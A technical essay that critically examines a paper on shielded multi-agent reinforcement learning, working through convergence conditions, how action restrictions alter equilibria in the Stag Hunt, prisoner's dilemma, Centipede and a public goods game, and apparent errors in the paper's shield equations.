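For the other guarantee, Chatterji and Acar prove that, under certain conditions, PLTD converges to the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy the rule. The agent must face a finite Markov decision process and keep a table with an estimate for each state-action pair. It must never take an unsafe action, try every safe one infinitely often, and explore less and less over time. Its learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace.

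They also require perfect safety information, meaning that every fact in the shield has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so each action is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The CartSafe shield would not meet this requirement even with perfect measurements, because the safety it assigns to the outward action varies with distance. The guarantee therefore applies only where a reweighting shield behaves like an ordinary action mask.

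Under these conditions the shielded policy is always safe, so the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The standard convergence proof then applies to the actions that remain.

In the off-policy version, the proof takes the maximum in X over safe actions only, while the printed loss takes it over all actions. This difference can change what the agent learns, although Chatterji and Acar describe it as a minor notational change. The agent never tries an unsafe action, so in a table the estimate for that action stays at its initial value. Suppose a step earns no immediate reward and leads to a state where the best safe action is worth 1 and a forbidden action has an initial estimate of 5. With γ = 0.9, the step is worth 0.9, but the printed loss uses a target of 4.5, and more experience will not correct the error. The on-policy version avoids this problem because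 the next action always comes from the shielded policy.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) had already put the restricted maximum into the update. In its example, ordinary Q-learning finds a path worth 3 that passes through an unsafe state. If a filter blocks unsafe actions only after training, the agent still heads for that path, cannot enter the unsafe state and ends up with 1. With the restricted maximum, the agent learns during training that this direction is worth only 1, and it chooses a safe path worth 2. The same correction works whether the learner tries the unsafe actions and learns their values correctly, as it does here, or never tries them, as in SMARL's proof.

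Chatterji and Acar extend the guarantee from tables to linear approximations of Q, citing a theorem by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. That theorem covers estimating the value of a fixed policy, and off-policy Q-learning with linear approximation can diverge, so the extension is doubtful for the off-policy version. They say convergence remains an open question for neural networks, which all their agents used.

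### Several learners at once

The convergence proof covers one agent in an environment that doesn't change. With several agents, it would apply to an agent that saw the full state while all the others kept fixed policies, and that agent would learn its best safe response to them. SMARL, however, allows agents a partial view of the state. Once the others learn too, each agent's environment changes as their policies change, and the proof no longer covers any of them.

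In particular, it does not show that the group reaches an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. The loser always has a reason to switch sides, so two learners can keep switching indefinitely. Shields that permit both sides do not prevent this.

If the learners settle, the proof does not show which equilibrium they will reach. In the Stag Hunt with shields that allow both actions, joint Stag and joint Hare are both consistent with the theorem. The agents in the proof cannot reach the mixed equilibrium because they become greedy as exploration fades.

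The theorem does not cover most of the game experiments because they used PPO rather than Q-learning. Apart from CartSafe, Chatterji and Acar used Q-learning only in Centipede, a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to continue or stop. They offer no convergence proof for groups of PPO agents, and the result that Yang and colleagues proved for shielded policy gradients covers only a single agent.

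A designer can recover the single-agent conditions by training the agents in sequence, as Brorholt and colleagues did, or by giving all agents but one a shield that allows only one action in each state. The second method fixes those agents' behaviour from the first episode, so the remaining agent can learn its best response if the other conditions of the proof hold.

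## How restricting actions changes a game's equilibria

The convergence proof for one shielded agent does not show where a group of learners will end up, but game theory partly answers that question. A shield that forbids actions leaves the agents with a smaller game, whose equilibria can differ from those of the original.

### The restricted game

Suppose each agent i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a mask that restricts it to a smaller set Bᵢ. In the restricted game, the agents and payoffs stay the same, but each agent chooses only from Bᵢ. *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games* (Oesterle and Sharon, 2023) uses a model of this kind to search for restrictions that benefit the whole group.

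Any equilibrium of the original game that uses only permitted actions is also an equilibrium of the restricted game, because an agent that could not gain by deviating when it had all its actions cannot gain when it has fewer. The restricted game can also have new equilibria, which exist only because the shield has removed an action that some agent would otherwise switch to.

Shields can therefore affect a group in three ways. They can lead the agents to an equilibrium of the original game, which is what equilibrium selection usually means. They can hold the agents at an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Or they can leave them a real choice, so that the outcome depends on how the agents learn.

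A reweighting shield that gives every action some chance of being safe removes no actions from the game. It changes the agents' initial policies, and its safety penalty changes what they maximise.

### The removal test

An outcome depends on the shields if, without them, at least one agent would gain by changing its behaviour while the others kept theirs the same. If no agent would gain this way, the outcome is an equilibrium of the original game.

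When shields forbid Hare in the Stag Hunt, both agents play Stag and earn 5. Without the shields, an agent that switched to Hare would earn only 3, so joint Stag passes the test. Joint Hare would also pass if the shields forbade Stag instead, so an outcome can pass the test without being good.

The prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Shields that forbid defection raise both rewards from 1 to 3, but cooperation fails the test because either agent could gain 2 by defecting if the shields were removed.

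The test concerns the agents' behaviour, not what their networks have learned. Chatterji and Acar state that agents still receive learning signals under a shield that leaves only one action, and a safety penalty computed from the base policy would train that policy to prefer the allowed action. Without such a penalty, an agent that has always played Stag may still have an untrained base policy. If the designer then switched off both shields, the agents would play Stag about half the time and would probably learn to play Hare. Removing one shield first is safer, because an agent whose partner always plays Stag earns more from Stag than from Hare and so learns to play Stag. The designer can then freeze that agent's policy while the other agent learns.

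Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, proposed a worst-case version of the test. A social law restricts the actions agents may choose. It is quasi-stable if, as long as the other agent obeys, each agent can secure a required payoff and no forbidden action would guarantee it more than its permitted actions do. For a convention, which leaves each agent exactly one action, this comparison matches the removal test.

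A law that leaves players more freedom than a convention does can be stable in games where no convention is stable. In Matching Pennies, every convention gives the losing player a reason to switch to the other side of the coin. A law that permits both sides is stable because it forbids neither action, so neither player can gain by breaking it.

When agents meet repeatedly, the test also depends on how they would react to a deviation. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A defector receives 5 once and 1 per round afterwards, instead of 3 per round. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, an agent gains nothing by defecting, so cooperation is an equilibrium. This equilibrium depends on the threat of retaliation, which a shield that forbids all defection removes. A rule that no agent may defect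 before its partner has done so would preserve the threat.

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) builds a similar check into learning from logical specifications. The algorithm considers candidate joint policies in decreasing order of total benefit. It checks whether adding punishments for deviation to each one can produce an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating. The algorithm does not guarantee the highest possible total benefit.

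### Full control and partial restrictions

If every agent has a shield that leaves it only one action in each state, the designer can produce any pure outcome, including one where a hunter plays Stag and gets −1 while the other plays Hare and gets 3. It is therefore unsurprising that agents play Stag when Hare is forbidden. Partial restrictions, which leave at least one agent a choice, are better evidence of what shields add to learning.

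In the Stag Hunt, shielding one agent is enough in principle to get both to play Stag. If the shield forces the first agent to play Stag, the second earns 5 from Stag and 3 from Hare, so it learns to play Stag too. In the prisoner's dilemma, forcing only the first agent to cooperate lets the second exploit it. The second earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it learns to defect, which leaves the shielded agent with 0.

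A partial restriction can also leave agents worse off than no restriction. Suppose each agent's shield raises its probability of playing Stag to a minimum q whenever it falls below q. Untrained agents start by playing Stag about 50% of the time and shift towards Hare until they reach the minimum, where each earns 5q² − 2q + 2 on average. This is less than the 2 each would earn without a shield if q is between 0 and 40%. If q is above 60%, Stag is always the better choice and they learn to play it all the time.

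| Minimum probability of Stag | Where untrained agents tend to end up | Average reward for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Joint Hare | 2 |
| 20% | Stag 20% of the time | 1.8 |
| 40% | Stag 40% of the time | 2 |
| 50% | Stag 50% of the time | 2.25 |
| 70% | Joint Stag | 5 |

With a minimum of 20%, the agents sometimes hunt but rarely together, so they lose more in penalties than they gain from joint hunts. The outcomes at 20%, 40% and 50% all fail the removal test, because each agent would gain by playing Hare more often.

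A centralised shield can also steer the agents without prescribing an equilibrium, by changing the payoff that follows a forbidden combination of choices. Suppose it forbids only mismatches and replaces each one with joint Hare. A hunter who chooses Stag while the partner chooses Hare then earns 2 instead of −1. Hare always earns 2, while Stag earns 5 if the partner also chooses Stag and 2 otherwise, so learners tend towards joint Stag even though the rule permits joint Hare.

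### Why a mixed equilibrium is hard to hold

The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, in which both agents play Stag 60% of the time, passes the removal test. Stag and Hare both earn 2.6 against a partner playing this mix, so neither agent can gain by changing its own. Learners still tend to move away from the equilibrium, because a drift in the same direction by both agents reinforces itself. Stag earns only 0.05 more than Hare when the partner plays Stag 61% of the time, but 0.5 more at 70%. If one agent starts playing Stag more often and the other less often, the two changes at first counteract each other, but any imbalance between them then grows.

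*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) leaves mixed equilibria out of its analysis because they are "extremely unstable" in this game. The removal test cannot detect this instability, since it checks only whether one agent would gain by deviating while the other keeps the same strategy. A designer also needs to know whether learners would return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance.

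An action mask cannot keep an agent playing Stag 60% of the time, because it can only permit or forbid an action. The shield has to set the probability directly or track how often the agent has played each action. Shielding only one agent doesn't ensure that its partner plays the equilibrium mix. If the shield holds the agent at exactly 60%, the partner does equally well with any mix. If the shield holds it at 61%, the partner does best by always playing Stag.

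### Designing restrictions in advance

Researchers studied restrictions on artificial agents long before they applied shields to reinforcement learning. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a range from laws that dictate every move to an empty law that forbids nothing, and illustrates it with robots on an n-by-n grid.

Their first traffic law sends all robots along one fixed loop through every cell. It prevents collisions without any sensors, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach the cell just behind it. Another law uses one-way lanes and priority rules at junctions, and requires robots to see adjacent cells. When an n by n grid has few robots for its size, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n steps, ignoring smaller terms. On the 100 by 100 grid, a 100-step trip would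 then take at most about 300 steps.

These guarantees assume that every robot obeys. The designer must also know what the robots can do and which goals they may receive. Even then, finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known efficient method works in every case. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for laws that achieve the agents' goals with as few constraints as possible. In the Stag Hunt, shielding one hunter restricts less than shielding both, but the shielded hunter's reward of 5 then depends on the other agent following its own interest.

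Oesterle and Sharon account for players' self-interest by looking for one restriction, identical for all players, that maximises a chosen measure of social benefit at the resulting Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm finds optimal restrictions under certain assumptions, and they report improvements in two standard games even where those assumptions may not hold. One of these games is Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver because each uses it for their own advantage.

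The other is the Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 120 minus their total output. Without a restriction, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If a rule caps output at 30 per firm, both produce 30 and earn 1,800. The outcome fails the removal test because, without the cap, either firm could earn 2,025 by producing 45 while the other stayed at 30. It fails even though the cap leaves the firms a wide range of choices. The cap also raises the price from 40 to 60, so it is an improvement only if the designer puts the firms' profits ahead of their customers' interests.

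Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, extends this line of work to restrictions that change dynamically.

### Changing rewards instead of actions

A designer can also leave every action available and change how the agents value outcomes. Peysakhovich and Lerer make an agent prosocial by having it value each outcome at (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. In the Stag Hunt with a bonus-free reward of 5 for joint Stag, a selfish agent prefers Stag when its partner's probability of playing Stag is above 60%. Prosociality lowers this threshold to (3 − 4α)/5. At α = 0.5 the threshold is 20%, well below the 50% probability with which untrained agents play Stag. Above α = 0.75, the agent prefers Stag whatever its partner does.

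Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only outcome that attracts learners in a two-player Stag Hunt. In their experiments with pairs, one prosocial agent worked almost as well as two. In groups of five, making the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial helped a lot, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when everyone interacted with everyone else. In a game where the lowest effort by any member determined the group's success, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that in social dilemmas such as the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent.

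Payments can steer agents without access to their internal rewards. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator that observes repeated play and pays agents according to their actions. The paper assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that in the long run each earns on average almost as much as the best single strategy would have earned in hindsight.

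In the Stag Hunt, their scheme would promise 6 to any agent that plays Stag alone, plus a small bonus to any agent that plays Stag. Playing Stag is then better whatever the partner does. When both agents play Stag, the mediator pays only the bonus, which it can set lower if the game will last longer.

For typical no-regret learners, the average payment per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. With 16 times as many rounds, the average payment halves but the total grows eightfold. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general.

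A mediator can sustain an outcome with payments that shrink to zero only if that outcome is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could gain 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so the mediator would have to keep paying each agent at least 2 per round. The gain found by the removal test is therefore the minimum payment each agent would need if payments replaced the shield.

Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which a mediator cannot steer the agents to the mixed equilibrium it wants using only payments that shrink over time. It can succeed if it also privately recommends an action to each agent, because the mediator then does the randomising and the agents need only follow its advice.

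### Changing how agents learn

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) presents Pareto-AC, an algorithm in which each agent evaluates its actions as if the others would respond in the way that is best for that agent. In the Stag Hunt, an agent compares a payoff of 5 for Stag with 3 for Hare, even if its partner currently plays Hare. The algorithm changes neither the game's actions nor its rewards.

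This optimism is justified only in no-conflict games, where all agents have the same favourite outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that reasoned this way would expect 3 from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so it would defect. In tests, Pareto-AC reached the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-player, two-action no-conflict games and in three larger ones.

The table compares what these approaches require and what their authors prove.

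| Approach | What the designer must know | What the designer must control | Main cost | Proven result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social laws (Shoham and Tennenholtz) | The agents' abilities and possible goals | The permitted actions, with full obedience | Less freedom and longer routes | No collisions and a bound on travel time on the grid |
| Restrictions chosen for welfare (Oesterle and Sharon) | The game and a measure of social benefit | One restriction for all players | Lost options | An optimal restriction under certain assumptions |
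| Prosocial rewards (Peysakhovich and Lerer) | That the game is a Stag Hunt, and the partner's rewards | The reward of at least one agent | Possible exploitation in other games | Joint hunting attracts learners from more starting points |
| Payments (Zhang and colleagues) | The game and a bound on the agents' regret | Payments, plus advice for mixed equilibria | A total that grows with the number of rounds | Play approaches the target while the average payment shrinks to zero |
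| Pareto-AC (Christianos and colleagues) | That the agents' interests do not conflict | The training of all agents | Computation that grows exponentially with the number of agents | Updates improve each agent's objective if policies are tables and steps are small |

More recent work tries to design incentives that make the desired outcome an equilibrium. *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025) adds penalties that give the game a single equilibrium at the planner's constrained optimum, so there is no need to select among several. The proof requires payoffs to curve so that each player has only one best response. If players can choose only from evenly spaced values, the equilibrium stays within one step of the optimum.

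Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, also require the incentives to respect each agent's own interests and the planner's economic limits. They derive conditions under which self-interested agents reach the best attainable social outcome as a Nash equilibrium. They find that the choice of social welfare function limits what individual agents can achieve, and that it has paradoxical effects when the planner gives some agents priority.

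## Experiments in two-player games

Chatterji and Acar tested SMARL on four games. Two, the Stag Hunt and Centipede, have only two players, and a third, a public goods game with a random multiplier, has a two-player version. The payoffs in these two-player experiments are simple enough to work out the equilibria by hand, so the removal test can be applied to each result by checking whether, without the shields, either agent would gain if it alone changed its behaviour.

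### Rewards and shield-based scores

Each result is an average over five training runs that differ only in their random seed. The ± figures are standard deviations across both runs and episodes, so a large one can mean that the runs ended differently or that play varied a lot within each run.

Chatterji and Acar take reward directly from the game. They compute "safety" and "cooperation" by applying a shield program to the agents' action probabilities at each step and averaging the results over the episode. In the Stag Hunt, the program treats Stag as safe and Hare as unsafe, so the cooperation score is the average probability of playing Stag.

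An agent whose own shield contains the program used for scoring gets a perfect score by construction, so reward is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on the rule being tested.

### Forbidding Hare in the Stag Hunt

Two agents played 25 rounds per episode, choosing at the same time in each round. Unshielded IPPO agents were the baseline. One shield marked Hare as unsafe. Another was meant to hold each agent at the mixed equilibrium, playing Stag 60% of the time. The training rewards and cooperation scores cover the last 50 training episodes.

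| Agents | Reward per round, training | Reward per round, evaluation | Cooperation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1.99 ± 0.03 | 1.99 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Shield that forbids Hare | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Shield for the mixed equilibrium | 2.57 ± 0.48 | 2.63 ± 0.43 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |

The unshielded agents settled on joint Hare. The payoffs alone are enough to explain this, since learners that start near 50% are below the 60% threshold. Chatterji and Acar instead attribute it to the instability of PPO's random policies, in which small deviations push agents towards a pure strategy.

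A pair that always hunts together earns exactly the payoff for joint Stag. Going by these results, that payoff was 4 in this experiment, not 5. This leaves most of the analysis of the game intact, because Chatterji and Acar still place the mixed equilibrium at 60% and joint Stag is still an equilibrium. An agent that switched alone from joint Stag would drop from 4 to 2 if Hare always earns 2, as they describe it, or to 3 if Hare earns 3 against Stag. Joint Stag passes the removal test in either case.

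The experiment shows little about learning, however. Chatterji and Acar write that the shielded agents "quickly and reliably play Stag", but the shield allowed no other action, so even an untrained pair would have earned 4 per round in its first episode. The comparison does confirm that joint Stag yields a higher reward than joint Hare and that the shield works as intended.

Switching the shields off after training and letting the agents continue to learn would be a stronger test, but the published results do not include this experiment.

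### Why the mixed shield should have no effect

The shield for the mixed equilibrium is more ambitious because it leaves both actions available. It keeps a record, called a buffer, of the agent's last 50 actions and compares the share of each action with the target. With f for the share of Stag in the buffer, the printed equations are:

distance for Stag = |0.6 − f|

distance for Hare = |0.4 − (1 − f)|

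The ProbLog program then uses each distance as the probability that the action is unsafe. This is meant to push an agent that has strayed from the target mix back towards it.

Suppose the agent has played Stag in 20 of the last 50 rounds, so f = 0.4. The target is 0.6, so the distance for Stag is 0.2. The agent has played Hare 60% of the time instead of 40%, so the distance for Hare is also 0.2. Both actions are therefore 0.8 safe, although the agent has played Stag too rarely and Hare too often.

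This happens for every value of f. With only two actions, each extra Stag is one Hare fewer, and 0.4 − (1 − f) equals f − 0.6. The two distances differ only in sign, and taking absolute values removes the sign. With d for the shared distance and π for the base policy's probability of Stag, the shielded probability is:

π × (1 − d) / (π × (1 − d) + (1 − π) × (1 − d)) = π

The factor 1 − d cancels, and the shield leaves the policy unchanged.

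The safety penalty doesn't help either, because its gradient is zero. The policy's safety is 1 − d whatever the current action probabilities are, so the penalty, −log(1 − d), depends on the agent's past actions and not on its present policy. Under these equations, a larger distance only lowers the safety score, whereas Chatterji and Acar say it leads to a stronger correction of the policy.

The one exception is at the start of a buffer, because the printed formula for the shares always divides by 50, even when the agent has taken fewer than 50 actions. Before the first action, both shares are 0, the distances are 0.6 for Stag and 0.4 for Hare, and a 50% chance of Stag becomes 40%. After 15 Stags and 10 Hares, which is the target mix, the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, so the shield still favours Hare. Since an episode lasts 25 rounds, the buffer would never fill if the program emptied it between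 episodes. But this effect initially pushes agents away from Stag, which makes the reported result harder to explain.

According to the paper's equations, a full buffer should make these agents behave like unshielded ones and end near joint Hare, but they played Stag 58% of the time. The software may use a different formula from the one in the paper, in which case the experiment tested a shield that the paper does not describe.

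### How close the agents came to the mixed equilibrium

The rewards can be used to check roughly how the agents played. The table shows the average reward each agent would get if both independently played Stag 58% of the time, under three sets of payoffs for which the mixed equilibrium is 60% Stag.

| Joint Stag | Stag alone | Hare against Stag | Joint Hare | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
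| 5 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2.55 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.94 |

The payoffs in the first row fit the reported reward of 2.57 but conflict with the reward of 4.00 for agents that always hunt together. The payoffs in the second row fit both results. The third row best matches the verbal description, in which Hare gives the same reward whatever the partner does and hunting alone brings a penalty. With those payoffs, however, the agents could get 2.57 only by coordinating. They would have to choose different actions in about 24% of rounds, compared with 49% if they chose independently.

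The agents seem to have randomised, rather than ending in different pure equilibria in different runs. If three runs had settled on joint Stag and two on joint Hare, for instance, Stag would have made up 60% of all choices, close to the 58% average, but the cooperation score would have had a standard deviation of about 0.49, far above the reported 0.08.

If the agents chose independently, the outcome nearly passes the removal test. Against a partner that plays Stag 58% of the time, Hare earns 0.05 or 0.1 more per round than Stag, depending on which of the two payoff sets with a joint-Stag reward of 4 applies, so an agent would gain very little by switching to Hare entirely. But learners would tend to drift away from this point unless something held them there. Chatterji and Acar suggest that the instability of the mixed strategy caused the large variation in reward.

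### A distance that points towards the target

A working version of the shield has to record whether the agent has played too much or too little Stag. One simple way is to keep the sign of the difference and penalise only the action that the agent has overused:

probability that Stag is unsafe = f − 0.6 if f is above 0.6, otherwise 0

probability that Hare is unsafe = 0.6 − f if f is below 0.6, otherwise 0

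The table compares the two versions for an agent whose base policy gives Stag a probability of 50%.

| Share of Stag in the buffer | Shielded probability of Stag, printed equations | Shielded probability of Stag, signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 37.5% |

The signed distance pushes the agents in the right direction, but it may be too weak to hold them at 60%. The shield multiplies the odds of Stag by at most 2.5, so an agent whose base policy plays Stag 1% of the time would play it at most about 2.5% of the time.

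The safety penalty would now matter, since playing more Stag makes the policy safer when f is below 0.6. Whether it matters enough depends on its weight. Suppose both agents play Stag 58% of the time. The game then gives Hare an advantage of 0.05 or 0.1 per round, while the penalty gives Stag an advantage of about 0.02 times its weight. The weight would have to exceed 2.5 or 5 for the agents to move back towards 60%. In the experiments it was 1. (This calculation treats each round separately and ignores any rescaling of rewards during training.)

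### Continuing or stopping in Centipede

In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop while a pot of reward grows. A player that stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If nobody stops, they split the final pot equally. In Chatterji and Acar's version, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 whenever a player continues. The player who moves first is random in each episode.

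The shield marks Stop as unsafe on every turn. The experiments used it with PPO and with ε-greedy and softmax Q-learners. Training lasted 500 episodes.

| Agents | Reward per episode, training | Reward per episode, evaluation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 42.35 ± 36.62 | 42.83 ± 35.81 | 0.83 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning with ε-greedy, no shield | 34.62 ± 46.59 | 34.70 ± 46.53 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |
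| Q-learning with softmax, no shield | 1.73 ± 1.01 | 30.10 ± 38.61 | 0.73 ± 0.21 |
| Each of the three with shields | 100.50 ± 0.00 | 100.50 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

As in the Stag Hunt, the shielded agents had no choice and played the full game from the start of training. The unshielded ε-greedy Q-learners have almost the largest standard deviation possible with their average reward, which is about 48. Most of their games must therefore have ended almost at once or run nearly to the end, with roughly a third in the latter group.

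Chatterji and Acar attribute the early endings to how the agents explore. Each untrained agent has a 50% chance of continuing at each step, so a pair gets through the first step only 25% of the time. Their chance of getting through all 50 steps is less than one in a billion billion billion. Agents rarely see the large rewards at the end, while stopping early gives them a small but reliable reward. A shield that forbids stopping solves this problem by taking the agents to parts of the game they would almost never reach by chance.

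The paper also states in its text that unshielded softmax agents do slightly better than ε-greedy ones, but in its table they earn less in both training and evaluation. Only their safety score is higher. A high safety score can mean little in this game because a single Stop ends it. If both agents continued with 83% probability at every turn, almost a third of games would end in the first step.

### The last mover's tie

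Chatterji and Acar describe Centipede as a game in which self-interest leads to early defection. They call immediate stopping the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best available from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If this were the only equilibrium, the shield would be keeping the agents at an outcome that fails the removal test.

The payoffs lead to a different conclusion. Chatterji and Acar combined a turn by each player into one step, so the stated maximum of 50 steps is 100 turns. Over a full game, the pot then grows from 1 to 201, and half of 201 is the reported reward of 100.5. The next table shows the choice at four of these turns, assuming the players continue at every later turn.

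| Turn | Pot before the turn | Reward for stopping | Reward for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 100.5 |
| 98 | 195 | 98.5 | 100.5 |
| 99 | 197 | 99.5 | 100.5 |
| 100 | 199 | 100.5 | 100.5 |

At the last turn, the mover gets half the pot plus 1 either way, because continuing adds 2 to the pot before it is split equally. At every earlier turn, continuing is strictly better if the other player will continue too. No player can gain by stopping, so full continuation is a Nash equilibrium and passes the removal test. It is also subgame perfect, because the same comparison holds from every point in the game.

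Stopping immediately is also an equilibrium. The last mover earns the same whether it stops or continues. If it stops, its partner gets only 98.5 and would do better to stop one turn earlier for 99.5. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. The outcome therefore depends on the last mover's choice. If it continues more than half the time, its partner should continue at turn 99, and both players should continue at all earlier turns.

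Chatterji and Acar also incorrectly describe immediate stopping as the first player's dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the partner does. Against a partner that always continues, stopping at once earns 1.5 and continuing earns 100.5.

The shield does select between two equilibria in this game, but the result depends on a small detail, the final increase of 2 in the pot. Without that increase, players who continued to the end would split the pot and get 99.5 each. The last mover could then gain 1 by stopping, so full continuation would fail the removal test. The usual argument for stopping at once would also hold.

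Discounting can also break the equilibrium, because it reduces the value of waiting. The calculation above, like the totals in the results table, does not discount later rewards. One step before the end, the second mover can stop for 98.5 or wait a step for 100.5, so it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.98 to prefer waiting.

### A public goods game with a changing multiplier

In the public goods game, each player receives 2 coins per round and decides whether to invest them (cooperate) or keep them (defect). The game multiplies the invested coins by a number f and divides the result equally between the two players, even if only one invested.

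Each round's multiplier, f, comes from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 1. Before choosing, each agent sees the current multiplier and the other's previous action. The agents played 500 episodes of 25 rounds each. The table gives an agent's reward for any f, with the value for f = 1.5 in brackets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2f (3) | f (1.5) |
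| **Agent defects** | f + 2 (3.5) | 2 (2) |

Defecting earns 2 − f more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. An agent that considers only the current round should therefore defect when f is below 2 and cooperate when f is above 2. But the pair does better under mutual cooperation than mutual defection when f exceeds 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when f is between 1 and 2.

Chatterji and Acar wanted agents to follow long-term expectations rather than react to each round's multiplier, f. Their shield keeps a running estimate of the mean of f. If the estimate is at least 1, the shield treats defecting as potentially unsafe. Otherwise it treats cooperating as potentially unsafe. They describe the target as the expected Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium of a game in which f always equals its mean.

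The target is wrong by that definition when the mean is between 1 and 2. With a mean of 1.5, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, yet the shield favours cooperation. Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that the shield errs towards cooperation in this range, and say that the rational strategy there would be mixed. But a rational player in a single round would not randomise, because at a mean of 1.5 defecting always earns 0.5 more. The game is mixed only in its motives, meaning that each player's interest conflicts with the pair's.

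### What the certainty term does

The shield's strength depends on how typical the current multiplier is. With z for its distance from the estimated mean, in standard deviations, and Φ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value, the certainty term is:

certainty = 1 − 2 × |Φ(z) − 0.5|

The shield sets the probability that the disfavoured action is unsafe equal to the probability of drawing a multiplier at least as far from the mean as the current one. This probability is 1 at the mean, about 0.32 one standard deviation away and about 0.05 two standard deviations away.

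Suppose the mean is 1.5 and an agent's base policy gives each action a 50% probability. If the current multiplier is also 1.5, defecting has a safety of 0 and the agent always cooperates. At a multiplier of 0.5 or 2.5, defecting has a safety of 0.68, and the probability of cooperating rises only to about 59%. Once the estimates are accurate, the certainty term is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the disfavoured action has an average safety of 0.5, but the shield is strict in some rounds and has almost no effect in others.

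### Results by mean multiplier

Chatterji and Acar compared shielded and unshielded PPO agents over the last ten episodes of training. The unshielded agents learned to respond to each round's multiplier, defecting when it was below 1 and cooperating when it was above 2. The shielded agents quickly adopted the intended behaviour. Their rewards varied less than the unshielded agents' and their cooperation was more stable, especially when the mean multiplier was between 1 and 2. When the mean was 0.5, they learned to defect and earned slightly less than the unshielded agents, because they missed some gains from cooperating in rounds with a high multiplier. Overall, they matched or exceeded the unshielded agents' reward.

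The payoffs make it possible to calculate what two reference pairs would earn per round. One pair always takes the action that the shield favours. The other consists of selfish agents that defect below a multiplier of 2 and cooperate above it. The last column gives what one agent could gain per round by switching from the favoured action to the selfish rule while its partner kept obeying. (The figures allow negative multipliers, which a normal distribution produces but the game's formal definition excludes.)

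| Mean multiplier | Favoured action | Reward if both always take it | Reward if both are selfish | Gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Defect | 2.00 | 2.19 | 0.03 |
| 1 | Depends on the estimate | 2.00 | 2.48 | 1.08 from cooperation, 0.08 from defection |
| 1.5 | Cooperate | 3.00 | 3.01 | 0.70 |
| 2.5 | Cooperate | 5.00 | 4.78 | 0.20 |
| 5 | Cooperate | 10.00 | 10.00 | Less than 0.01 |

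The agents can see the multiplier, so ignoring it always lowers their expected reward, though very little at a mean of 0.5 and almost nothing at 5. If they could not see it, the favoured action would pass the removal test at means of 0.5, 2.5 and 5 and fail at 1.5. A mean of 1 is the shield's threshold, so small errors in the estimated mean can change which action the shield favours, and different runs may produce different rules.

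The row for 1.5 matters most because a shield should help with a social dilemma there. Always cooperating would earn 3.00, no more than two selfish agents would earn. The selfish agents also cooperate in the rounds where cooperation earns the most and avoid it in the rounds where it makes both lose money.

The actual shield could do better than that because it is soft. Suppose an agent maximises its reward in each round minus the safety penalty, which has a weight of 1. At a mean of 1.5, it would always cooperate when the multiplier is above about 1.2, always defect when it is below about 0.9, and randomise in between. This is close to the best rule for the pair, which is to cooperate whenever the multiplier exceeds 1. Two such agents would average about 3.4 per round, compared with 3.01 for selfish ones.

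This would explain how shielded agents could earn more than the baseline in a prisoner's dilemma. The gain would come from the certainty term as much as from the rule itself, because the term lets agents ignore the rule when the multiplier is unusually low. However, Chatterji and Acar introduced the term to guide agents less strongly when the agents are uncertain about the environment.

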